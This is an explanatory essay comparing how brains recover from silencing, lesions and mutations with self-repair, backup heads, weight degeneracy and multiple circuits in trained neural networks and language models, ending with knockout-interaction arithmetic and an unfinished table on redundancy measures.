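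The mice differed in ways these averages don't show. In some, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also eliminated selectivity in the right, whereas silencing the right barely affected the left. This is probably because the pole touched the right whiskers, which mainly send signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. In mice with a dominant hemisphere, the plan did not recover in either hemisphere after the dominant one had been silenced.

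Yet both hemispheres normally carried the same information, and Chen and colleagues could predict the lick from either. A second copy protects the plan only if damage to the first doesn't spread to it, which is hard to tell from recordings of normal activity.

The hemispheres have to meet two conflicting requirements. The intact one must not follow its silenced partner, but the silenced one must follow the intact one in order to recover. To see how they manage both, Chen and colleagues fitted a simple model to trials without any silencing:

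x(t + 1) = α·x(t) + β·y(t)

Here x is how strongly one hemisphere's activity favors a particular lick, y is the same quantity for the other hemisphere, and α and β set how much each contributes to the next value of x. β could take one value when x was strong and another when x was weak, and the other hemisphere had less influence when x was strong. After one-sided silencing, the intact hemisphere still has a strong signal, so the silenced hemisphere has little effect on it. The intact hemisphere can then restore the silenced hemisphere's weak signal.

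Chen and colleagues also tested this directly by silencing one hemisphere late in the wait. The other hemisphere lost more of its selectivity on trials where its signal was already weak, though the statistical evidence for the difference is modest.

### How close this comes to self-repair

One-sided silencing resembles self-repair in transformers more closely than the other biological knockouts considered here. Recovery takes less than two seconds, which is too fast for practice to explain and probably too fast for cells to make new channels. As with the name movers in GPT-2, removing one source does limited damage because another can supply the answer. The correction also depends on what is missing, much as the iterative inference hypothesis proposes that a later layer in a transformer adds the answer only if it isn't already there.

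Small artificial networks and language models can also both tolerate damage that their training never included. Chen and colleagues trained small networks on the same task, and some of them recovered from silencing even though they had never experienced it in training. Recovery required that the networks begin with two modules only weakly connected to each other, that training change only the connections within each module, and that the units be nonlinear. Self-repair likewise appears in language models trained without dropout.

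The match is far from exact. GPT-2's backup heads contribute little until the name movers are removed, whereas both hemispheres hold the plan all along. Also, once the mouse has stopped touching the pole, the plan exists only as ongoing activity, so silencing every copy destroys it. In a transformer, the word "Mary" is still in the text after the name movers are removed, and a later head can attend to it again.

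Perhaps the biggest difference is that an ablated head stays ablated for the rest of the forward pass, while the light that silences the mouse's hemisphere goes off before the mouse has to lick. The hemisphere is working again by then, so part of what Chen and colleagues measured was the recovery of the silenced area itself. A closer comparison would require the mouse to respond while the area is still silent.

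*The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* describes silencing two areas that control a mouse's forelimb, separately and together, including during the period when the mouse had to respond. Silencing both impaired performance more than silencing either one, even with a weaker laser. The paper suggests that the areas may be redundant, or that other areas may compensate when one is silenced. In a transformer, an experimenter could compare each surviving component's contribution before and after the ablation, which would help separate these explanations. The mouse's behavior doesn't show whether the contributions of the remaining areas changed.

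A slower kind of takeover occurs when an experimenter silences the same area day after day. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports using light to suppress an area for eye movements in one hemisphere. On the first day, the mice had great difficulty moving their eyes toward the side opposite the suppressed hemisphere. Over the following days, the same suppression had much less effect, and more neurons in the other hemisphere came to represent the impaired direction. Suppression with light avoids the inflammation and scarring that follow an injury, so the takeover doesn't require them. But the takeover took days of repeated suppression, and a single forward pass has no equivalent to that.

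### Brief silencing and permanent lesions

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found in both rats and songbirds that temporarily switching off a brain area did more harm than destroying it.

Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after a permanent lesion of the motor cortex. Injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely impaired the skill, even though the drug probably reached a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had destroyed. In one rat that underwent both procedures, the drug disrupted performance, but ten days after the lesion the rat pressed the lever as well as before. In another group of rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted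 the skill, even for only 50 milliseconds at a time.

In zebra finches, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with a destroyed Nif began singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were much like before. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, so the change in song is unlikely to have come from the drug leaking into HVC.

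The traditional explanation for this discrepancy is that the silenced area is needed for the skill, and the lesioned animals do well only because their brains have had time to compensate. A common argument for brief silencing is that it gives the brain no time to adapt. The alternative explanation is that other areas contain the skill, and suddenly silencing this one disrupts them.

To decide between them, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side of the brain. They analyzed the four birds that had lost more than 80 percent of Nif. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after an average of 1.3 hours, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

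A permanent lesion therefore has the same kind of immediate effect as the drug. Earlier studies had missed this effect because birds usually don't sing for a day or two after surgery. Relearning probably doesn't explain the recovery, at least in the experiments where the animals couldn't practice between the lesion and the test. Each animal also regained its skills in its own peculiar form, which new learning would probably not have reproduced.

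Otchy and colleagues also simulated HVC as a chain of neurons, each of which triggers the next with some help from Nif. Without that help, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, and activity traveled more slowly or stopped partway along the chain. The chain recovered when the neurons could lower their thresholds to regain their usual activity. The birds showed the same pattern, singing more slowly and breaking off more often just after the lesion, then improving. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could also produce this pattern.

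These results favor the second reading for song, but Nif still matters because HVC needs its input until it has had time to adjust. Otchy and colleagues call such an input "permissive", meaning that the behavior immediately depends on it but gets no essential information from it. An "instructive" input supplies information or a computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Removing either kind can ruin the behavior at first, so an experiment that ends after an hour may not distinguish them. The case is less complete for the rats because researchers had not identified the circuits that produce the lever presses.

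A permissive input resembles a head whose output stays near a large constant that later layers depend on. Mean ablation keeps that constant. The songbird equivalent would be to replace Nif's signals with an uninformative input of about the right strength, which is much harder than injecting a drug. Unlike the later layers of a transformer, HVC can adapt to the missing input by the next day.

Brain researchers had long suspected such effects, but Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, says in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that nobody had shown them so explicitly. The effects also occur in monkeys. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021) inactivated the primary motor cortex while recording from premotor areas on both sides of the brain. Neurons there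 changed their firing rapidly and profoundly, but not all in the same way. A change in a surviving area could be compensation or further disruption, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell which.

### Recovery of the pyloric rhythm

The pyloric circuit can also recover, more slowly, from losing the input of a nerve that carries neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how the circuit's channels and synapses behave. After researchers cut or block the nerve, the rhythm can become irregular, as Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues describe, or stop. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, Stolting and Beer review earlier experiments and report that normal activity returns over several days, sometimes in bouts before it stabilizes. The recovered circuits often have different conductances than before, so they haven't simply reversed the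 damage.

Individual cells can also recover. Pyloric neurons isolated in a dish don't fire on their own at first, and they fire steadily when stimulated. After three days, the same stimulation produces normal-looking bursts.

Around 1980, John Miller and Allen Selverston developed a way to remove a single neuron from the circuit by filling it with fluorescent dye and killing it with light. This is about the closest physiological equivalent to ablating a single attention head. The remaining cells may be able to retune their conductances afterward, but the circuit has only one LP neuron and therefore no duplicate to take its place in the three-phase pattern. The millions of working parameter sets in the simulations by Prinz and colleagues all included an LP cell, so they give no reason to expect recovery without one.

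### A feedback rule for conductances

The leading explanation for the recovery is homeostatic regulation, in which a neuron adjusts its own properties to keep its average activity near a target. Pyloric neurons appear to use the calcium that enters them as an indicator of how active they have been. Stolting and Beer represent the process with a simple rule. When the target is a single value, the rule is:

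τ × (rate of change of θ) = target activity − average activity

θ is the neuron's bias, which sets how easily it becomes active, and τ makes the adjustment slow. Suppose the target is 0.3, on a scale where 1 is full activity. If the average has fallen to 0.1, the right-hand side is +0.2, so θ rises and the neuron usually becomes more active. If the average is 0.5, θ falls.

It is not obvious why such a rule should restore a rhythm, because it contains no information about the order in which the cells fire. A neuron that is fully active for 30 percent of every cycle has an average activity of 0.3 whether it fires at the right moment or the wrong one, and so does a neuron that stays at 0.3 without bursting. Real pyloric circuits still recover the correct order.

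Stolting and Beer studied this in 100 three-neuron model circuits that had different parameters but similar, realistic pyloric timing. They applied the rule to the LP and PD neurons, moved both neurons' biases away from their working values, and let the rule run. For 80 of the circuits, they found targets that reliably restored the rhythm.

The targets only have to distinguish working circuits from the failing ones that the rule can reach. In real lobsters, LP bursts for about 26 percent of the cycle and PD for about 39 percent. If a model circuit can have both of those averages only when its cells fire in the right order, a rule that restores the averages also restores the order. In 14 of the circuits, every pair of averages that occurred with a working rhythm also occurred without one, so no targets could guarantee recovery, and it depended on the state the disturbance had left the circuit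 in.

In another circuit, raising LP's bias lowered its average activity, so the rule pushed it in the wrong direction. The rule can also disrupt a circuit's already good rhythm if its targets are badly chosen.

Regulating more cells usually helped. When Stolting and Beer let the rule adjust the PY neuron as well, they found targets that restored the rhythm after each of the 27 disturbances they tried in 99 of the 100 circuits. Animals may not need individually tailored targets, either. Among the 80 circuits that the two-neuron rule could regulate reliably, 97 percent of pairs had at least one set of targets that worked for both. In a more varied collection, where the cells had to fire in the right order but not with realistic timing, the figure was 69 percent.

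These conditions favor recovery because the disturbances changed only biases that the rule could adjust, so a perfect repair was always possible in principle. If the circuit lost a channel or a cell, the rule might be unable to reach any working combination of settings, whatever its targets. The model is good evidence that local regulation can restore a circuit's output, but only weakly supports the idea that it can make up for a missing part.

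### Changes that don't follow the rule

Some changes in the pyloric circuit don't fit this account. Archila and Prinz (2012), in *Investigating synaptic plasticity in the crab Cancer borealis pyloric circuit*, held a PD neuron 25 millivolts above or below its baseline voltage and measured the inhibitory synapse it receives from LP. Raising PD's voltage markedly weakened the synapse, whereas a homeostatic response should have strengthened it.

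Archila and Prinz then used more than four million pyloric-like circuits from the 2004 simulations to look for another feature of the rhythm that the change might correct, such as its period or burst length, but found none. The result comes from a few trials on one synapse, but it shows that a change after a disturbance isn't necessarily compensation.

Compensation can also occur without feedback from activity. Neurons that make extra channels for the A current also develop a larger opposing H current. When Jason MacLean and colleagues (2003) injected lobster neurons with RNA for the A-current channel, both currents grew and the cells' firing hardly changed. The extra A current affected firing noticeably only when the researchers blocked the H current.

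They then injected RNA for a mutant channel that could not carry current, and the H current increased again. A rule based on activity can't easily explain this, because the mutant channel added no current for the cell to offset. The increase must have depended on the production of the channel itself.

### Mutations and temporary suppression

A similar separation between losing a function and triggering compensation occurs in genetics. The clearest example concerns blood vessels in zebrafish, not nerve cells. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compares temporary suppression with permanent mutation of *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels. Injecting embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to a gene's mRNA and stops the cell from making the protein, temporarily reduced the protein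 by about 80 percent and caused severe defects. But fish with a permanent mutation that probably destroyed the protein's function developed almost normally. Fewer than 5 percent had bleeding in the brain, and the mutants grew into fertile adults.

The morpholino might simply have been toxic. If so, it should have harmed the mutants as much as other embryos. Rossi and colleagues injected the offspring of parents that each had one working copy of the gene, picked 32 embryos with vessel defects, and checked their genes:

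| Working copies of *egfl7* | Expected if all were equally vulnerable | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 17 |
| One | 16 | 12 |
| None | 8 | 3 |

Embryos without a working copy were clearly underrepresented among those with defects, accounting for only one of 42 at half the dose. A different suppression method, which blocks mRNA production, also caused vessel defects. Toxicity therefore can't account for most of the difference.

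Rossi and colleagues next compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Two related *emilin* genes were also more active in the mutants, and none of the three increased after temporary suppression. The Emilins share an important functional region with the missing protein, and injecting *emilin* mRNA along with the morpholino prevented the circulation defects in a significant share of the embryos. This is degeneracy in the biological sense, because the Emilins are different proteins that can do part of the missing protein's job.

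Temporary suppression also removes the protein, so the lack of the protein can't be what triggers the response. Later experiments in zebrafish and mice traced the trigger to the breakdown of faulty mRNA from the mutated gene. Mutations that prevent the gene from producing any mRNA don't trigger the response, and their effects are more severe.

*Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy et al., 2026) identified a protein, ILF3, that connects this breakdown to the increased activity of related genes. The response depends on matching genetic sequences. The Whitehead Institute reports that the response weakened when the researchers mutated the sequence involved.

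Two permanent knockouts of the same gene can therefore give different results, even if the animals have had equally long to adapt. A mutation that leaves faulty mRNA may make the gene look dispensable by hiding effects that appear when a mutation leaves no mRNA. To interpret a knockout, an experimenter needs to know both when and how the gene was disrupted.

Lasting genetic changes can also be hard to detect in a neuron's output. Mizusaki and O'Donnell describe a study of four types of mice with mutations linked to autism. In all four, the inhibitory input to certain neurons in the sensory cortex had fallen more than the excitatory input. In one type, excitation was at 35 percent of normal and inhibition at 15 percent. Yet the neurons' overall response to stimulation was unchanged in every type, because the larger loss of inhibition made up for the loss of excitation. The researchers speculated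 that homeostatic regulation during development had produced this balance.

Mizusaki and O'Donnell warn that if a mutation changes one property and development compensates by changing another, a treatment that returns only the first to normal could make the circuit worse. The second property would still be compensating for a change that the treatment had reversed.

### Retraining pruned language models

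A language model can adapt to a permanent loss in a comparable way only through retraining. Engineers often retrain models after pruning, which permanently removes weights or neurons, usually to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez pruned the neurons most strongly associated with a concept and then retrained the models. Performance recovered quickly, and the concept reappeared in other neurons, including some in earlier layers and some that had already responded to related meanings.

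Recovery through retraining resembles the recovery of eye movements in mice over several days, since in both cases surviving units took on a new role after repeated experience. It is less like homeostatic regulation, because retraining adjusts the weights according to errors in the model's output and so directly favors changes that restore the lost ability. The feedback rule for pyloric neurons uses only each cell's own activity, so the rhythm returns only when it happens to accompany the activity that the rule restores.

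Ordinary ablation studies don't retrain the model, so anything it can still do after the ablation relies on weights it already had. When a pruned model has been retrained, or an animal is tested weeks after a lesion, a recovered ability may depend on changes made since the damage. Recovery then shows that the system could learn to do without the missing part, but not that it had a backup before the damage.

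## Different trained networks and different circuits for one task

Training the same network several times from different random starting points is like comparing pyloric circuits from many animals, with each training run corresponding to one animal. Nearly all of the language model experiments above examined a single trained version of each model.

Researchers can also find several circuits within a single trained model that work equally well for one behavior. In this case, it is less clear whether the variety comes from the model or from the search method.

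### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, so it resembles the pyloric circuit more than a transformer does. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of these networks on four tasks. In the task most like the pyloric rhythm, the network has to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. In the others, it has to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, or compute its position from its speed and direction.

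For each version of a task, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks with different starting weights and stopped each one at a similar, low error. They then measured how much the networks differed at three levels. For behavior, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay between the pulses, and recorded how widely the networks' errors spread. For dynamics, they fitted a rule to each network that predicts its activity at one moment from its activity before, and compared the rules of every pair. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' connection matrices:

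distance = smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all P

Here P reorders the units of the second network, because unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another. The measure still counts some differences that don't matter. In these networks, for example, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the output unchanged.

| Change | Variation in behavior | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
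|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | Less | More |
| Stronger feature learning | More | Less | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Regularization | Less | Less | Less |

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels, and in one task also by lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. Harder tasks left the networks with fewer workable internal dynamics, yet their weights ended up further apart. The likely reason is feature learning, in which a network reshapes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks required more feature learning, so the weights moved further from their different starting points. When the researchers increased feature learning directly, the weights again moved apart while the dynamics became more alike. Behavior on longer trials became more varied, possibly because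 the networks had fitted the training conditions too closely.

The result for network size holds only when the strength of feature learning stays fixed. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied. The regularization penalties pushed many weights to zero or restricted the connection matrix to a few dominant patterns.

Huang and colleagues compared whole networks and did not search for circuits inside them, so the variety lies in the networks themselves. Their behavioral test also resembles the experiments with heat and acidity in crabs, since networks that did equally well under familiar conditions differed under unfamiliar ones. Weights and dynamics showed opposite trends, so a wide spread of parameters, as in the pyloric simulations, is weak evidence for an equally wide spread of mechanisms.

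### The same language model trained again

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of small Pythia transformers. With the originals, this gives ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their starting weights and the order of their training text.

Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters. The runs' answers to individual questions agreed less closely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same model scored about 0.5. If chance alone produced agreement on 25 percent of questions, a score of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to about 63 percent of them.

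Some components form in every training run, but not always in the same layer. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looks for previous-token heads in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes and cites the 2004 pyloric simulations as a biological parallel. The heads emerged at about the same time, around 1,000 steps into training, but in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not ablate them, so the runs could still differ in how much they depend on these heads.

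In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 versions of each of several small GPT-style models and compared heads of every type. They matched each head in one version with the head in the same layer of another version that had the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads of deeper models more consistent and hardly affected performance. This fits the finding that regularization makes recurrent networks more alike.

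The residual stream also looked more consistent between versions than the heads that write to it. But Bali and colleagues measured the two with different scores, so the size of the gap means little.

They also ablated heads to test whether those that were consistent across versions of the model were the important ones. In later layers, ablating a head tended to do more damage if the head had no close match in other versions. If that is right, some of the heads that matter most in one version are the least likely to exist in another. However, the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

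He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, returned to the Mary and John task with ten runs of Pythia-160M. They took the outputs of a few heads from a prompt with one correct answer and put them into a run on a prompt with a different correct answer. If the model then preferred the first prompt's answer, those heads were enough to carry it. All ten runs were between 91 and 99 percent accurate on the task, but the number of heads needed to carry the answer on more than 90 percent of prompts varied:

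| Heads needed | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

A different cutoff would change these counts, but the runs would still differ. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and on 23.6 percent in another. The differences are in the trained models and don't come from an incomplete search, because for the runs that needed three or more heads, He and colleagues had checked all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs.

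GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture but a different training recipe needed two each. On a test of induction, the search found no sufficient set of fewer than twelve heads in any of the ten Pythia runs. This supports the suspicion that removing five induction heads may do little damage because many others are already performing induction.

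He and colleagues did not measure self-repair, so it remains unclear how much repair varies between runs. Their results still weaken conclusions drawn from one run per model size, including Gupta and colleagues' finding that self-repair drops sharply.

### Weights that can change without changing the function

In the earlier example of an attention head, only the product W_O W_V affects the output. In Pythia-160M, these two matrices contain 98,304 numbers for each head. The invertible matrix M from that example has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so the head's weights can vary in 4,096 independent directions without changing what the head does, whichever other parts an experimenter removes.

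*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a way to count the parameters that do matter. It begins with a loss that measures how far a network's outputs move from their original values when its weights change. Under the ordinary training loss, a network that gives different answers with the same average error would count as equivalent. If V(ε) is the volume of weight settings that keep this new loss below ε, the effective number of parameters is:

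N = 2 × (d log V / d log ε)

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the allowed values run from −√ε to √ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks this range tenfold, and the formula gives N = 1. A weight with no effect on the output keeps its whole range and adds nothing to N. With a loss of w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly and the weight counts as half a parameter.

Some differences in weights leave a network's output unchanged only on familiar data. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, a, on the training text. The next layer receives w₁a + w₂a, so only the sum of the two weights matters. A network with weights of 1 and 1 gives the same output as one with weights of 2 and 0. But ablating the first neuron removes half of the signal in the first network and all of it in the second, and the outputs would also differ on any new text that made the neurons' activations differ.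 This is much closer to biological degeneracy than the rewritten attention head is. Pyloric circuits with similar normal rhythms can likewise respond differently to heat.

### Averages and paths

Averaging the weights of two working networks can fail for much the same reason as averaging the conductances of one-spike neurons. For example, a tiny network might work whenever the product of its two weights is 1. The settings (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both work, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), has a product of about 4.5. On a graph, the working settings form a curve close to the two axes, like the L formed by the one-spike neurons, and the average falls off that curve.

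A path nevertheless connects the two settings, because the first weight can fall gradually while the second rises to keep the product at 1. Gonçalves and colleagues found a similar path between two pyloric circuits with very different parameters, which also had to change together. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant accuracy between separately trained image classifiers.

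Averaging networks also raises a problem that averaging pyloric circuits does not. Every crab has one identifiable LP neuron, so a researcher knows which cells to average. A network's units have no fixed order, so averaging two networks unit by unit can combine unrelated functions even if both networks contain exactly the same units. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one image classifier to match another's. For some wide networks, performance then hardly dropped anywhere along the straight line between the two sets of weights, including at their average. In those cases, averaging had originally failed because the units were in different orders, not because the networks worked differently.

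Solutions may be harder to connect when the task is harder. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on networks without feedback, in which harder tasks led to more isolated solutions with steeper barriers between them.

Training can also change how a network does a task while its performance stays nearly constant. He and colleagues followed one Pythia-160M run over a long stretch of training while accuracy on the Mary and John task stayed between 94 and 100 percent. The share of prompts on which the best single head was sufficient fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size twelve times and grew overall from one head to five. Similarly, a living neuron keeps replacing its ion channels while the rhythm continues.

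### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether different circuits found in a single model with fixed weights reflect different mechanisms. In their task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and has to supply the target. The words in each prompt come from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. Since the task is always to copy, there is no obvious reason for the mechanism to change with word frequency.

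Their search procedure starts with every connection between components. It resample-ablates them one at a time, using a prompt that lacks the repetition, discards a connection if the output hardly changes, and keeps the rest as the circuit. The procedure produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using five conditions and three fresh samples of text for each condition.

In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column shows how much of the full circuits' accuracy remains with only the connections found in all five conditions.

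| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 160 million | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| 410 million | 45% | 43% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 39% | 37% | 14% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. But repeated searches within one band still produced most of the variety, so word frequency can't be its main cause.

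The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in only one condition and added them to those found in all five. The average gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain in the condition the connections came from, which suggests that they were not specialized for it. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters, though any one circuit may lack some of these shared connections.

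In another test, which did not rely on the search, the researchers moved the residual stream at the last word from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that the residual stream came from at least 94 percent of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The search method helps explain this variety. Suppose either of two connections, A or B, can carry a signal by itself. If the search discards A first, B becomes indispensable and stays in the circuit. If a small difference in the text leads it to discard B first, A stays. The resulting circuit depends on the order in which the search discards connections, but that order matters here only because the model contains both A and B.

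Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of variety: a search that gives different results when repeated, several equally good subsets of connections, and separate pathways in the model. They have direct evidence for the first two. Confirming the third would require removing several of the circuits in a targeted way. When they removed a circuit, the rest of the model scored zero in 69 of 75 cases and at most 0.44 percent in the others. A complete spare circuit would probably have preserved some accuracy, so this result limits how separate any pathways could be.

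Coarser tests can hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search discarded. Doing this raised the accuracy of the connections found in all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so even a very incomplete circuit could look nearly sufficient.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also separate their finding from two others that are easy to confuse with it:

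| Finding | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra effect | The weights | What later components contribute after a knockout |
| Weight-space degeneracy | The function or its loss | The weights |
| Several circuits for one task | The weights and the task | The connections that a search selects |

The pyloric simulations are closest to the second row, with conductances in place of weights. They resemble the third row only because both involve many structures for one output. The 75 circuits are partial descriptions of five models, while each simulated pyloric circuit is a complete system.

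### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

The circuits might have seemed interchangeable because the tests were too weak to detect different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. They trained ten such models, and seven learned both rules.

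Ablations done before the search for circuits confirmed that the rules depended on different parts of the model. In six of the seven models, removing the attention heads from the top three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and removing the MLPs from the same layers did the reverse.

The search and the transfer tests then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and worked almost perfectly on each other's text. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests are therefore unlikely to miss an equally clean division between word frequencies, but they might still miss a subtler one in a large model trained on ordinary text.

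The main result also held on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. Connections specific to one band again helped nearly as much in the others. Circuits for rare words were usually larger in the copying task, but not in this one.

### Every circuit in a toy network

When a network is small enough to search exhaustively, an unstable search can't be the reason for finding different circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

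Most of these circuits also had many explanations. XOR, for example, can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to assign each neuron a logical operation that fit its activity. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

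The researchers checked every sub-network, so the 85 circuits are real. But the count includes any sub-network that works, and some probably differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. The hundreds of interpretations arise because the standard for a valid explanation is loose enough for incompatible ones to meet it, and a better search would not reduce their number. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

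Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. The toy task may exaggerate the problem, because XOR has only four basic inputs and so offers few chances to rule an interpretation out. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical operations at once, the number of interpretations fell, with no clear further drop after four operations. Similarly, separately trained recurrent networks had more similar dynamics when their tasks were harder.

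## What single and joint knockouts can establish

When a network has several ways to do a task, removing one part at a time can fail to reveal any of them. In the simplest case, a system has two parts, A and B, and either is enough for an output of 1. Removing only one leaves the output at 1 because the other still produces it. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

The interaction is the part of the joint cost that the two separate costs don't account for:

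interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B

Here the effect of the joint knockout minus the effects of the two single knockouts is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. An experimenter who ran only the single knockouts would conclude that neither A nor B contributes to the output, although they are its only sources. The experimenter also couldn't distinguish them from a third part, C, that does nothing.

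Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each part adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The output needs both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B cancels 0.7 of A's output | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In a two-part system with an output of 1, single knockouts fully account for the parts' contributions only when each part adds half of the output. When the output needs both parts, removing either one reduces it by 1, so the two separate losses add up to 2, twice what the system produces.

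In the last row, A adds 1 and B is a counterweight that offsets part of this, so the intact output is 0.3 and removing B alone raises it. The interaction is positive, as it is with a backup, even though only A can produce the output. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that a second route exists. The experimenter also has to test removing B once A is gone, which destroys the output if B is a backup but changes nothing if B is a counterweight.

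Testing parts in pairs can fail for the same reason as testing them one at a time. If any one of three parts is enough to perform a function, no single or double knockout impairs it, and the parts' importance appears only when all three are knocked out.

The choice of score can also create an interaction. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 4 logits in the intact model, and removing A or B lowers the lead by 3 whether or not the other has been removed, so there is no interaction in logits. The lead is then 1 after one knockout and −2 after both. Leads of 4, 1 and −2 correspond to a 98, 73 and 12 percent probability of choosing the right name over the wrong one. Each single knockout lowers this probability by 25 percentage points, but the joint knockout lowers it by 86, well over the sum of 50, which looks like a large interaction.

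### Measures of redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed measures of redundancy and degeneracy that also compare single parts with larger groups. They used information instead of damage. The mutual information between a group of parts X and an output O is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Mutual information can't show which of two things influences the other, so the method injects random noise into one group of parts at a time. As Paclet and Duprat explain, any resulting change in the output must come from that group. For a system of n parts, the two measures are:

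redundancy = (sum of MI for each part alone) − MI for the whole system

degeneracy = sum over k of [average MI for groups of k parts − (k/n) × MI for the whole system]

Redundancy is high when the information in each part adds up to much more than the information in the whole, which means the parts largely carry the same information. Degeneracy is high when small groups of parts carry more than their proportional share of the whole's information.

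In a small example, four parts each control three yes-or-no features of the output. We assume that a group's information, in bits, is the number of different features it can change.

| What the parts control | One part | Two parts | Three parts | All four | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
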